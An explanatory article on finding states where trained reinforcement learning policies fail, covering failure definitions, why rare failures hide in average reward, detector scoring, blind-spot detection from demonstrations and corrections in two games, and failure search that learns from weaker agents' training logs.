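# Identifying states where learned reinforcement learning policies fail

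## What a failure state is and how a detector is judged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Go and Atari games and to control simulated and real robots. A program trained this way can score well on average and still fail badly in particular situations. Methods for finding those situations include learning from people doing the task, searching with a second program, comparing models that should agree, asking a person for help, and raising an alarm while the machine is running. All of these methods need a definition of failure and a way to count hits and misses.

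### Basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. An agent, the program that acts, interacts with an environment in steps. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The agent usually receives only an observation, which is a partial description. For example, a child hidden behind a parked van is part of the state of a street but is missing from the car's camera image. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward.

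A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems it is a neural network, which may output a single action or a probability for each possible action. A rollout is one complete run of the policy from a start condition to the end of the task. The return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With exact Q-values for the best possible policy, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. In practice a network has to estimate Q-values, and its estimates are least accurate where there is little data.

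Several of the methods were first tested on policies trained by imitation, in which a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. These policies fail in much the same ways as reinforcement learning policies, but they have no reward to maximise and so usually no Q-values to inspect.

### A wrong action now, or a failure later

Researchers use "failure state" in two senses. In the first, it is a state where the policy's action is unacceptable, whatever the outcome. For example, a policy that accelerates when the car is approaching a red light at 50 km/h is wrong even if the crossing is empty. In the second, it is a state from which the run is likely to end badly, even if the current action is the best one available. For example, a car that entered an icy bend too fast may be about to hit the barrier even if it is now braking perfectly, because the mistake happened seconds earlier on the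 straight.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, give definitions that distinguish these exactly. In their setting, an action can have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached. A fail state is one that must never occur, such as the car in the barrier. A state is unsafe if no policy can guarantee avoiding fail states from there. A fault is a safe state paired with an action that can lead to an unsafe one. On the icy road, the fault is the late braking on the straight, and the states in the bend are unsafe. To check a given policy, one assigns the value 1 to every fail state, and to every other state the highest value among the states the policy's action could lead to. The policy is safe from a state if that state's value is 0.

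This is a worst-case definition, so one possible bad outcome makes a state unsafe, however improbable it is. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses probabilities instead. The tester chooses a start condition x, such as the shape of a race track or a robot's initial pose, and everything else that varies in the agent or the environment is treated as random. f(x) is then the probability that a run of this policy from x ends in failure. Suppose there is a very small chance that a tyre will burst on a dry bend. The bend is unsafe in the worst-case sense if no policy could rule out a crash, but f(x) there is close to zero.

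The two senses also need different labels, because only a judge who knows what the right action would have been can label a wrong one, whereas a rule applied at the end of the run is enough to label a bad outcome. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts a run as failed if its return has not reached a set threshold by the time limit. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 once the task is complete. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts a robot that closes a box and damages the lids as successful. Agia removed successful runs with unacceptable behaviour by hand before using the rest as examples of normal operation.

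It also matters whether the failure was avoidable. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorts the failures from 15,000 simulated driving tests by whether a change in the car's behaviour would have avoided them. Changing the planner under test could have avoided about half. If a search doesn't separate these from the unavoidable failures, engineers will spend time on crashes that no policy could have prevented.

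### Why trained policies fail

The hardest cause of failure to fix is a feature missing from the observations. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies policies trained in a simulator whose observations leave out something that matters in the real world. Suppose a simulator represents every vehicle as a box with a speed. An ambulance with its siren on and a delivery van then look identical to the policy, so it has to respond to both in the same way. More training in that simulator will not help, and a detector that looks for unusual observations will miss the problem because this observation is ordinary. An observation is a blind spot if it fits at least one situation in which the policy's action is unacceptable.

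Other failures come from states that training rarely visited. A policy collects data from the states its own behaviour leads to, so a competent driving policy spends little time recovering from skids and has little data on how to do it. Agia says that robot arms trained from demonstrations can also face situations that are within the range of the training data but have few examples nearby, and that a change in the scene too small for an engineer to notice can be enough to cause this.

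The world may also behave differently from the simulator, for example because friction is lower, a motor is worn or commands arrive late. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) describes a policy as resting on the assumption that actions have roughly the effects they had in training. When an action doesn't have its usual effect, nothing in the policy's input marks the result as abnormal, so the policy keeps computing actions from the new state as usual. The paper's test cases use policies for seven standard games and control tasks, with some of the chosen actions replaced by different ones during the run.

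The last cause is another agent that steers the policy into states where it fails. How often a state occurs in normal operation then doesn't indicate how risky it is. A board position that ordinary play reaches once in a million games will come up in every game if an opponent has learned to force it. Similarly, a human driver who finds that a robot car always yields can exploit that at every junction.

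### Searching, raising an alarm and asking

Testing before deployment tries to find failures while their consequences are still small. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. The tester needs a simulator or a machine they can risk damaging, control over the start conditions, and a rule for recognising failure, but doesn't need access to the network's internals. For example, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a black-box method that uses knowledge of the task to concentrate tests where failures are likely. On four benchmarks, it reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random tests.

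A detector that raises alarms during a run works under tighter constraints. Nobody chooses the start condition, and at each step the detector must predict whether the run is heading for failure using only the observations and actions so far. Often there are no examples of failure to train it on. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tests detectors built without such examples, on the grounds that nobody can list every way a robot might fail. Many detectors also need access to the policy network, either to read its internal activity or to sample several actions and compare them, which takes time. *ReAP* (2026) reports that a robot policy runs in 67 milliseconds, while the slowest detector takes 776.

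Each time an agent asks a person for help, it takes some of that person's attention, and the person must be able to supply a correct label or action, or take control. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* leaves weighing queries against mistakes to future work, but the simplest version is a short rule. Let p be the probability that the policy's next action is unacceptable, M the loss from the mistake and q the loss from a query. If the person always gets it right, the agent should ask when p × M is greater than q, that is, when p is greater than q/M. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad as a query, the agent should ask whenever p exceeds 0.001. This rule demands more of a failure predictor than a search does, because it needs the probabilities to be about right, while a search only needs the dangerous states ranked near the top.

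### Why average reward hides rare failures

If a normal run earns 100 points and a crash earns 0, a policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs averages 99.99, and an ordinary comparison would not distinguish it from a perfect policy. A realistic penalty does not solve the problem. If a crash loses a million points, the true average is about zero and the policy is worthless, but a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the measured average will be 100.

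If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, which is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean runs therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, and a single failure in that many runs raises the bound by more than half.

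Drug regulators use the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule also applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence.

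Uesato and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained five agents by reinforcement learning to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent fell once in about 110,000 runs. A tester picking start conditions at random would need more than 300,000 runs, more than the training had used, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. They also measured the failure rates of 50 versions of an agent saved at different points in training. Average return usually rises during training, but the failure rate did not decrease steadily, and the last version was not the safest.

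Importance sampling tests dangerous start conditions more often and then corrects the estimate for this, which can reduce these numbers considerably. The estimate still relies on the tests coming from the same conditions the policy will meet in use. If the simulator has no ambulances, for example, even three hundred thousand runs without a failure give no evidence about how the policy behaves around them.

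### Scoring a detector

A detector's results fall into four groups: failures it flags (true positives), failures it misses (false negatives), successes it wrongly flags (false positives) and successes it does not flag (true negatives). The usual scores are ratios of the counts in these groups.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP) |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of failures caught: TP / (TP + FN) |
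| False alarm rate | Share of successes wrongly flagged: FP / (FP + TN) |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and (1 − false alarm rate) |
| Detection time | In a failed run, the first step at which the detector raises an alarm |

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Some detectors set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of successful runs to limit the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random.

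No single score is enough to judge a detector. Agia showed GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, a single picture of a simulated robot closing a box and asked whether the robot was failing. GPT-4o flagged every run as a failure, so its recall was perfect but its balanced accuracy was 0.5.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether errors are counted per step or per run. Agia counts a false alarm if the detector goes off at any step of a successful run. By that measure, a detector that wrongly flags one safe step in a thousand will raise a false alarm in about 26% of successful 300-step runs, if the errors are independent.

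The hardest problem is that failures are rare. If a policy fails once per 1,000 runs and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, then in 100,000 runs the detector catches 90 of the 100 failures but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 successes. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are real, a precision of 1.8%. Its F1 is 0.03, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.925. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09%.

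Whether 1.8% is too low depends on how the detector is used. In a search for failures before deployment, each alarm requires one more simulator run, and finding one failure per 57 runs is a large improvement on one per 1,000. In a moving car, where each alarm requires the driver to take the wheel, 56 of every 57 takeovers would be unnecessary.

Published results can look better than this because the test policies fail often. *ReAP* compares seven detectors on three real robot tasks (folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes) and finds balanced accuracies from 0.51 to 0.90. The policy failed in 25% to 50% of those runs. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 could mean 90% recall with a 10% false alarm rate. With such a detector, three alarms in four are real when a quarter of runs fail, but fewer than one in a hundred are real when one run in 1,000 fails.

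When failures are rare, the area under the precision–recall curve is more informative than ROC-AUC, because it falls when false alarms far outnumber correct ones. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to score failure predictors for reinforcement learning agents, including one that parks a simulated car. They also found a fault in the labels used by earlier studies, which came from training logs and so recorded whether the agent failed at that stage of its training. When they re-ran 4,547 of the parking start conditions with the finished agent, only 91 outcomes (2%) changed. But 71 of those changes were recorded failures that the finished agent passed. There were only about 118 recorded failures in all, so most of them were out of date. In the other 20 cases, the finished agent failed where an earlier version had parked.

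## Blind spots learned from demonstrations and corrections in two games

When a policy's observations leave out something important, someone who can see what is missing has to label its failures. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* collects these labels from an oracle and trains a detector on them, so that the agent can ask for help where it is likely to go wrong. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extends the experiments to imperfect oracles and policies and tries two ways of getting better labels. In both papers, the policies came from reinforcement learning, the oracles were programs, and the "real world" was a modified version of the training game.

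### The definition

In the papers' version of the ambulance example, a self-driving car trained without emergency vehicles can't tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it drives on in both cases.

Let o be an observation and π(o) the action the policy chooses in response. A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in the real state s and 1 if it is not. Observation o is a blind spot if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that produces o. For example, "big white vehicle behind" is a blind spot for a policy that drives on, even if only one such vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance.

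The policy's confidence can't be used to detect this. A common way to estimate uncertainty, which other researchers tested in simulated traffic, is to compare several networks trained for the same job. But every network trained in that simulator learned to keep driving, so they would agree. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the missing feature makes the uncertainty estimates misleading, so the mistakes occur where confidence is high.

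Even retraining on real roads would not help much if the policy cannot distinguish an ambulance from any other big white vehicle. Suppose the penalty is 500 points for failing to pull over for an ambulance and 1 point for pulling over for an ordinary car, and one big white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. Driving on loses 0.5 points on average and pulling over loses about 1, so the best available policy never pulls over for big white vehicles, including ambulances. If the penalty for blocking an ambulance is 5,000 points instead, the best policy pulls over for all of them.

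Both papers therefore leave the policy as it is and train a separate model to estimate how likely each observation is to be a blind spot. This only works if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For example, the car can recognise a large white vehicle even though it can't recognise an ambulance. If ambulances came in every size and colour, the detector would have to flag all traffic or none of it.

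### Two kinds of misleading label

The oracle judges real states, but the agent can only record each judgement against the observation it received. The papers call the resulting confusion state representation noise. For example, the car may get 50 "acceptable" labels for driving on near a big white vehicle and then one "unacceptable" label, without being able to tell what was different. If the oracle is reliable, a single "unacceptable" label proves that the observation is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe.

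Action mismatch noise arises when the oracle never judges the policy's action. In a demonstration, the oracle does the task and the agent compares each of the oracle's actions with the one the policy would have chosen. The agent records a difference as "unacceptable", but both actions may have been fine. For example, a good driver could either overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it.

The experiments compare five ways of collecting labels:

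| Feedback | Who determines the states visited | When the agent records "unacceptable" | Action mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The policy, until the oracle stops it | The oracle stops it | No |
| Demonstrations | The oracle | The actions differ | Yes |
| Reviewed demonstrations | The oracle | The actions differ and the oracle, when asked afterwards, rejects the policy's action | No |
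| Random states, judged | Chance | The oracle rejects the policy's action | No |
| Random states, compared | Chance | The actions differ | Yes |

All five have state representation noise. The random versions serve as a benchmark, since nobody can place a car and its driver in randomly chosen traffic situations.

### Combining the labels

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle conflicting labels, but it can miss a blind spot whose labels are mostly "acceptable". The MIT CSAIL news article *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* gives the example of a policy that acts correctly nine times out of ten in the ambulance situation, which a majority vote would label safe.

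The papers use the Dawid–Skene algorithm instead, a method from 1979 that is now common for combining answers from crowdsourced workers. It estimates three quantities from the labels alone: α, the share of observations that are blind spots; b, the share of "unacceptable" labels that blind spots receive; and s, the share that safe observations receive. Together, b and s make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix. The algorithm works as follows:

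1. For each observation, take the share of its labels that are "unacceptable" as a first guess at the probability that it is a blind spot.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate α, b and s.
3. Recalculate the probability for each observation with Bayes' rule. If k of its n labels are "unacceptable", the probability is αbᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [αbᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − α)sᵏ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

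The papers set s to 0 for corrections and any other feedback in which the oracle judges the policy's action directly, because a reliable oracle never rejects an action at a safe observation. Demonstrations require estimating s as well.

A majority vote would classify an observation with the labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as safe, where 1 means "unacceptable". But if the labels came from corrections, s is 0, so a safe observation could not have produced the 1, and the probability of a blind spot is 100%.

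If the five labels, one "unacceptable" and four "acceptable", came from demonstrations, the probability that the observation is a blind spot depends on the confusion matrix. Suppose that 10% of observations are blind spots (α = 0.1), that 40% of the labels at blind spots are "unacceptable" (b = 0.4), and that the policy differs harmlessly from the oracle 10% of the time at safe observations (s = 0.1). The blind spot term is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.0052 and the safe term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0590, so the probability is 8%, slightly below the 10% before any labels. If harmless differences occurred only once in 1,000 labels, the same five labels would give 85%.

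Five "acceptable" labels are weak evidence that a state is not a blind spot when the dangerous case is rare. If only one in 1,000 encounters at a blind spot involves an ambulance, five such labels lower the probability that the state is a blind spot from 10% to 9.96%.

### From labels to a detector

The oracle labels only some observations, so the papers train a random forest (a set of decision trees whose votes are averaged) to predict labels for the rest. Training gives more weight to observations whose Dawid–Skene labels are more certain.

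Blind spots are usually rare, so a forest that labeled every observation safe would be right most of the time. To prevent this, the papers repeat the blind spot examples until there are as many of them as safe ones. They choose the forest's settings by cross-validation, using the F1 score. But a forest trained on balanced data will overestimate how common blind spots are. The papers therefore hold back 30% of the data and choose the threshold at which the forest flags a share of it equal to Dawid–Skene's estimate of α. If that estimate is 5%, the detector flags roughly the riskiest 5% of observations. The weakness is that any error in the estimate directly changes how often the agent asks for help.

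### The games and the oracles

In Catcher, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. In the training version, the reward is higher the closer the paddle is to being under the fruit. The modified version is the same on the left half of the screen, but on the right half some of the fruit is bad. For bad fruit, the reward rises with the paddle's distance from it, and the player loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath. The policy observes the positions of the paddle and the fruit but not the type of fruit, so it moves under good and bad fruit alike.

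In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Passing a pipe earns 10 points, crashing loses 10, and the training version adds a small reward for flying high between pipes. In the modified version, some pipes are copper and cause dangerous winds. Flying high near a copper pipe loses 100 points, but the policy can't observe what a pipe is made of.

To build the oracles, the researchers trained another agent on each modified game with the missing feature visible. Its Q-values give the best action in each state and how much worse every other action is. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one accepts anything except the worst mistakes. The researchers set the cutoff for these mistakes at the 95th percentile of all Q-value differences in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird. A lenient oracle is closer to how a sensible person would supervise a car,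 but it creates fewer blind spots to learn from and more harmless differences in demonstrations.

### How well the detector found blind spots

Dawid–Skene was much better than a majority vote on random states with either oracle. It also did well on demonstrations with a strict oracle, but did no better than the majority vote on them with a lenient one, because too many safe observations had "unacceptable" labels.

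These are the F1 scores for the full method in Catcher. "Seen" observations are ones that received labels, and "unseen" ones did not.

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
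| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

Labels at random states gave nearly perfect detection with a strict oracle, so the algorithm can cope with both kinds of noise. The main difficulty is which states get labelled. With a strict oracle, the three realistic kinds of feedback scored about the same, because the oracle interrupted the policy at the first deviation and corrections covered much the same states as demonstrations. With a lenient oracle, the policy got closer to danger before the oracle stopped it, and corrections did much better.

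Demonstrations miss these states because the oracle is good at the game. In Catcher, it moves away from bad fruit from the start, so almost all of its labels are for states where the paddle is far from the fruit. The policy under test moves towards bad fruit, into states that no demonstration covered. In Flappy Bird, the oracle flies low as it approaches copper pipes, while the policy flies high.

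### What happened when the agent could ask

The more practical test is whether the detector improves the agent's score. The policy played the modified game, and whenever the detector flagged an observation, the agent asked the oracle for the best action, took it and went back to following the policy. These are the results in Flappy Bird:

| Method | Strict: reward | Strict: share of steps with a query | Lenient: reward | Lenient: share of steps with a query |
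|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

With a lenient oracle, the detector trained on corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, with 14% of the queries. That is a large improvement for so few questions, but an average score of −125 means the bird still regularly flies into danger. This is partly because of the threshold, which, as *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* notes, treats an unnecessary question and a mistake as equally bad, although a mistake in this game loses 100 points and a question has no penalty.

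Reviewing the demonstrations unexpectedly made the results worse, because it removed false "unacceptable" labels that had helped keep the agent out of danger. In Catcher, the detector trained without the review flags states far from the bad fruit, simply because the policy and the oracle differ there. The agent asks early, the oracle tells it to move away, and it never reaches the dangerous area. After the review, those states count as safe, so the agent moves towards the fruit without asking. Once it is close, the detector still doesn't flag anything because it has no data from nearby.

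In Flappy Bird, the same thing happens as the bird approaches copper pipes. This explains why reviewed demonstrations gave little benefit, but not why the score was 57 points lower than the score from never asking. The papers give no error ranges for these rewards, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The F1 score and the reward can rank the methods differently. With a lenient oracle in Catcher, the detector trained on demonstrations had a much lower F1 score than the one trained on corrections, but it led to more reward because it queried for help more often and so kept the agent from making mistakes.

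### Filling the gaps in the labels

Corrections leave the worst states unlabeled, because the oracle stops the policy before it reaches them. If a game of Catcher starts with the paddle close to a bad fruit, the detector has no data for that situation.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues filled this gap by estimating where the policy would have gone. They used the corrections data to model how each action changes the observation, then copied every "unacceptable" label forward to the next few observations the model predicted. Some of these observations may be safe, and mislabelling them leads to extra queries. In Catcher, the method worked about as well as letting the policy run into danger without interruption and labelling what happened, which isn't feasible with a real car. The method also improved the reward in Flappy Bird.

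They also added corrections to an existing set of demonstrations, with 250 labels in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird. A limited amount of monitoring then raised the reward in both games. For a driving policy, a person could provide most of the data by driving normally and then supervise the policy for a shorter time.

Independent work supports combining demonstrations and corrections. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compared several kinds of simulated feedback for teaching agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Corrections reduced the damage with the least feedback, and comparing the agent's actions with demonstrations was less effective on its own. The best order depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the agent had to push a box around hazards, and after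 them when it had to avoid vases.

### Imperfect oracles and policies

The original experiments assumed that the oracle always demonstrates the best action and that the policy is optimal in its own simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in Catcher. Their imperfect oracle picked at random among the acceptable actions, and their imperfect policy had less training. Each test used 50,000 demonstration labels:

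| Oracle | Policy | Accuracy of combined labels | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

The imperfect oracle nearly doubled the accuracy of the combined labels. Dawid–Skene splits observations into two groups by their patterns of labels, without using any information about what the groups mean. When both the oracle and the policy are optimal, they never differ on the left half of the screen, where the game is the same as in training, but they sometimes differ harmlessly on the right half. The algorithm therefore separates observations with no differences from all the others, and groups many safe observations with the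 blind spots. An oracle that varies its actions differs from the policy everywhere, but much more often at blind spots, so the two groups correspond to safe observations and blind spots.

Yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm underestimated α, the share of blind spots, so the threshold was too high and the agent asked for help too rarely. The forest had become much better at ranking observations by risk, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.6 for the optimal oracle. When the researchers gave the algorithm the true value of α, the agent earned a higher reward with the imperfect demonstrations than with the optimal ones. A more realistic fix was to use a third of the labels on optimal demonstrations to estimate α and the rest on varied ones to train the forest.

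The paper's abstract reports that relaxing the assumptions helped the models perform better. The labels did improve, but when both assumptions were relaxed, which is the most realistic case, the reward was less than half of what it was when neither was relaxed. The high reward for the imperfect policy with an optimal oracle is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent asked for help at half of all steps and a poorly trained policy does less harm in this game, where it often fails to reach the bad fruit.

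The number of labels is another obstacle. Even for a game with only three numbers in its observation, 50,000 labels would take a person almost 14 hours at one per second. The researchers suggest that for policies that use camera images, where no two observations are exactly the same, the labels would have to be grouped by similarity before being combined.

### When the human has blind spots too

A helper who takes over is not always safer than the agent. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) gave the agent and the human different weaknesses and trained a blind spot model for each. The "human" was again a program.

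The cause of the agent's errors is also slightly different. In the doctoral thesis *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, Ramakrishnan (2019) distinguishes agents that can't observe a feature from agents that can observe it but have learned to ignore it. A car may have a camera that can detect ambulances but ignore that signal because it never affected the reward in the simulator.

The method first looks for features that help to predict the human's actions in demonstrations but that the policy ignores. It drops any that add nothing to what the policy already uses. It then labels states in two ways:

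- In the simulator, where the policy is assumed to be optimal, a state is a human blind spot if the human's predicted action has a much lower Q-value than the policy's.
- In the demonstrations, a state where the two differ is an agent blind spot if one of the ignored features is present, such as an ambulance nearby. Otherwise the method treats the difference as a human error.

Two random forests learn from these labels. At each step, the agent acts if its predicted risk is no higher than the human's. Otherwise, the human acts.

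The researchers tested this method on a version of Catcher and a simulated three-lane motorway. On the motorway, the agent had trained without ambulances and the human drove badly near trucks. Handing control to whichever had the lower predicted risk earned far more reward than using either alone. It did almost as well as a hand-off rule trained directly in the modified world, which no one would have in practice. When the researchers added random errors to the human's driving, the method did better than that rule, which had trained with a human who made no random errors.

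Feature selection was essential. The trees beside the road were green in the simulator and red in the modified world. Without feature selection, the detector treated red trees as a sign of danger and gave the human control all the time. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar would make the same mistake.

The method assumes that the agent and the human are never both blind in the same state. If an ambulance and a truck approached together, it would still assign control to either the agent or the human. It also needs at least a rough signal for the ignored feature. In the paper's example, a sensor detects 30% of ambulances, so the agent could hand over control only for those.

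### Tests with people

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left tests with human users to future work. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) followed up with real people, but looked for their blind spots instead of the agent's.

Participants had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes and then prepared 25 orders in a mock kitchen. The researchers had left the salt and sugar unlabelled, so nobody could tell them apart. About 24% of actions were mistakes. The salt and sugar accounted for 7% of actions, and slips such as forgetting an ingredient accounted for the other 17%. The model had to infer from each person's actions which ingredient locations they couldn't identify. It got this exactly right for about 30% of participants, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. A version that assumed people almost never make random slips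 did much worse, because it treated every slip as another blind spot.

The same model also works on trained policies. One test used a reinforcement learning agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a grid but couldn't observe colour. After 100 recorded actions, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent was missing only colour. This is more useful to an engineer than a list of dangerous observations, because it indicates which sensor to add. But the method requires someone who already knows every relevant feature and the right action in every state.

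Other research shows how far people's corrections differ from those a program generates. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it necessary. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script rather than a learned policy. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

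People supervising the better robot failed to correct 2.8% of its mistakes, but they interfered with 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With the worse robot, they missed 11.3% of the mistakes and interfered with only 2.0% of the good attempts. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They think people expect more of a competent robot and so intervene at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

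Both errors matter for blind spot detection. The pipeline assumes that people never correct the agent at a safe observation. If they make unnecessary corrections at 9.8% of safe observations, the probability that the labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 from the earlier example indicate a blind spot drops from 100% to about 8%. Demonstrations give the same probability, so corrections would lose much of their advantage. Estimating the rate of unnecessary corrections from the data would help, preferably for each person separately, because the rate varied widely between participants.

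A well-trained policy usually makes almost no mistakes, but nobody in this study supervised a robot that reliable. People may miss more mistakes after hours without seeing one.

It may still be better to let people intervene than to ask them for ratings. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people working with a robot volunteered less feedback than they gave when the system asked for it, but the volunteered feedback was more sensitive to safety violations. The feedback they gave when asked was mostly positive, perhaps because of how the question was worded.

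People also need time to notice a mistake and react, whereas a program can reject an action the moment the policy chooses it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, when the robot moved in a direct or easily readable way, people corrected the better robot with about 15% of its path left and the worse one with less than 5% left, even though the arm had been heading for the wrong place from the start. A detector that put the label at the moment of correction would flag the end of the movement and treat the original mistake as acceptable.

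## A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The detectors in Catcher and Flappy Bird needed an oracle that knew the right action. When a simple rule can recognise a failure, such as a crash or a fall, a tester can search for failures without an oracle. But a well-trained policy fails so rarely that a failure predictor has almost nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Their reinforcement learning agents ran only in simulators, where some drove a racing car and others kept a humanoid standing. A failure state here is a starting condition from which the run is likely to fail.

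### Learning from earlier failures

The method needs a network that estimates f(x), the probability of failure from start condition x. Training it on the results of running the finished agent from random starts would take too many runs. The median humanoid agent falls about once in 110,000 runs, so collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million runs, about 40 times as many as were used to train the agent.

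The training log already contains far more failures, and using it required no new simulation. For each run, the log records the start condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore, and whether the run failed. The network learns to predict whether a run failed from the other three. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and used the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

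The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, it provides 100 times as many failures for learning g. The network may still get h badly wrong for the finished agent, but that error would multiply every start's score by the same number and leave their ranking unchanged.

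### Searching for the first failure

If the tester knew f exactly, the fastest search would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous start. With a learned f, the highest score may be an error, and the search could get stuck on a harmless start. The researchers therefore used this procedure:

1. Draw a batch of random start conditions (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid).
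2. Score each one with the network.
3. Run the agent from the start with the highest score.
4. If it doesn't fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

In TORCS, the driving simulator, the start condition is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall. For the humanoid, the start condition is a standing pose and a failure is a fall. The researchers tested five agents on each task. These are the medians:

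| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to the first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including this training time, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

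Larger batches worked better. With a tenth as many starts to choose from, the medians rose to 23 and 173 runs, and with ten times as many they fell below 5 and 33. This is evidence that the highest scores were not mostly errors, since choosing more selectively would otherwise have made the search worse.

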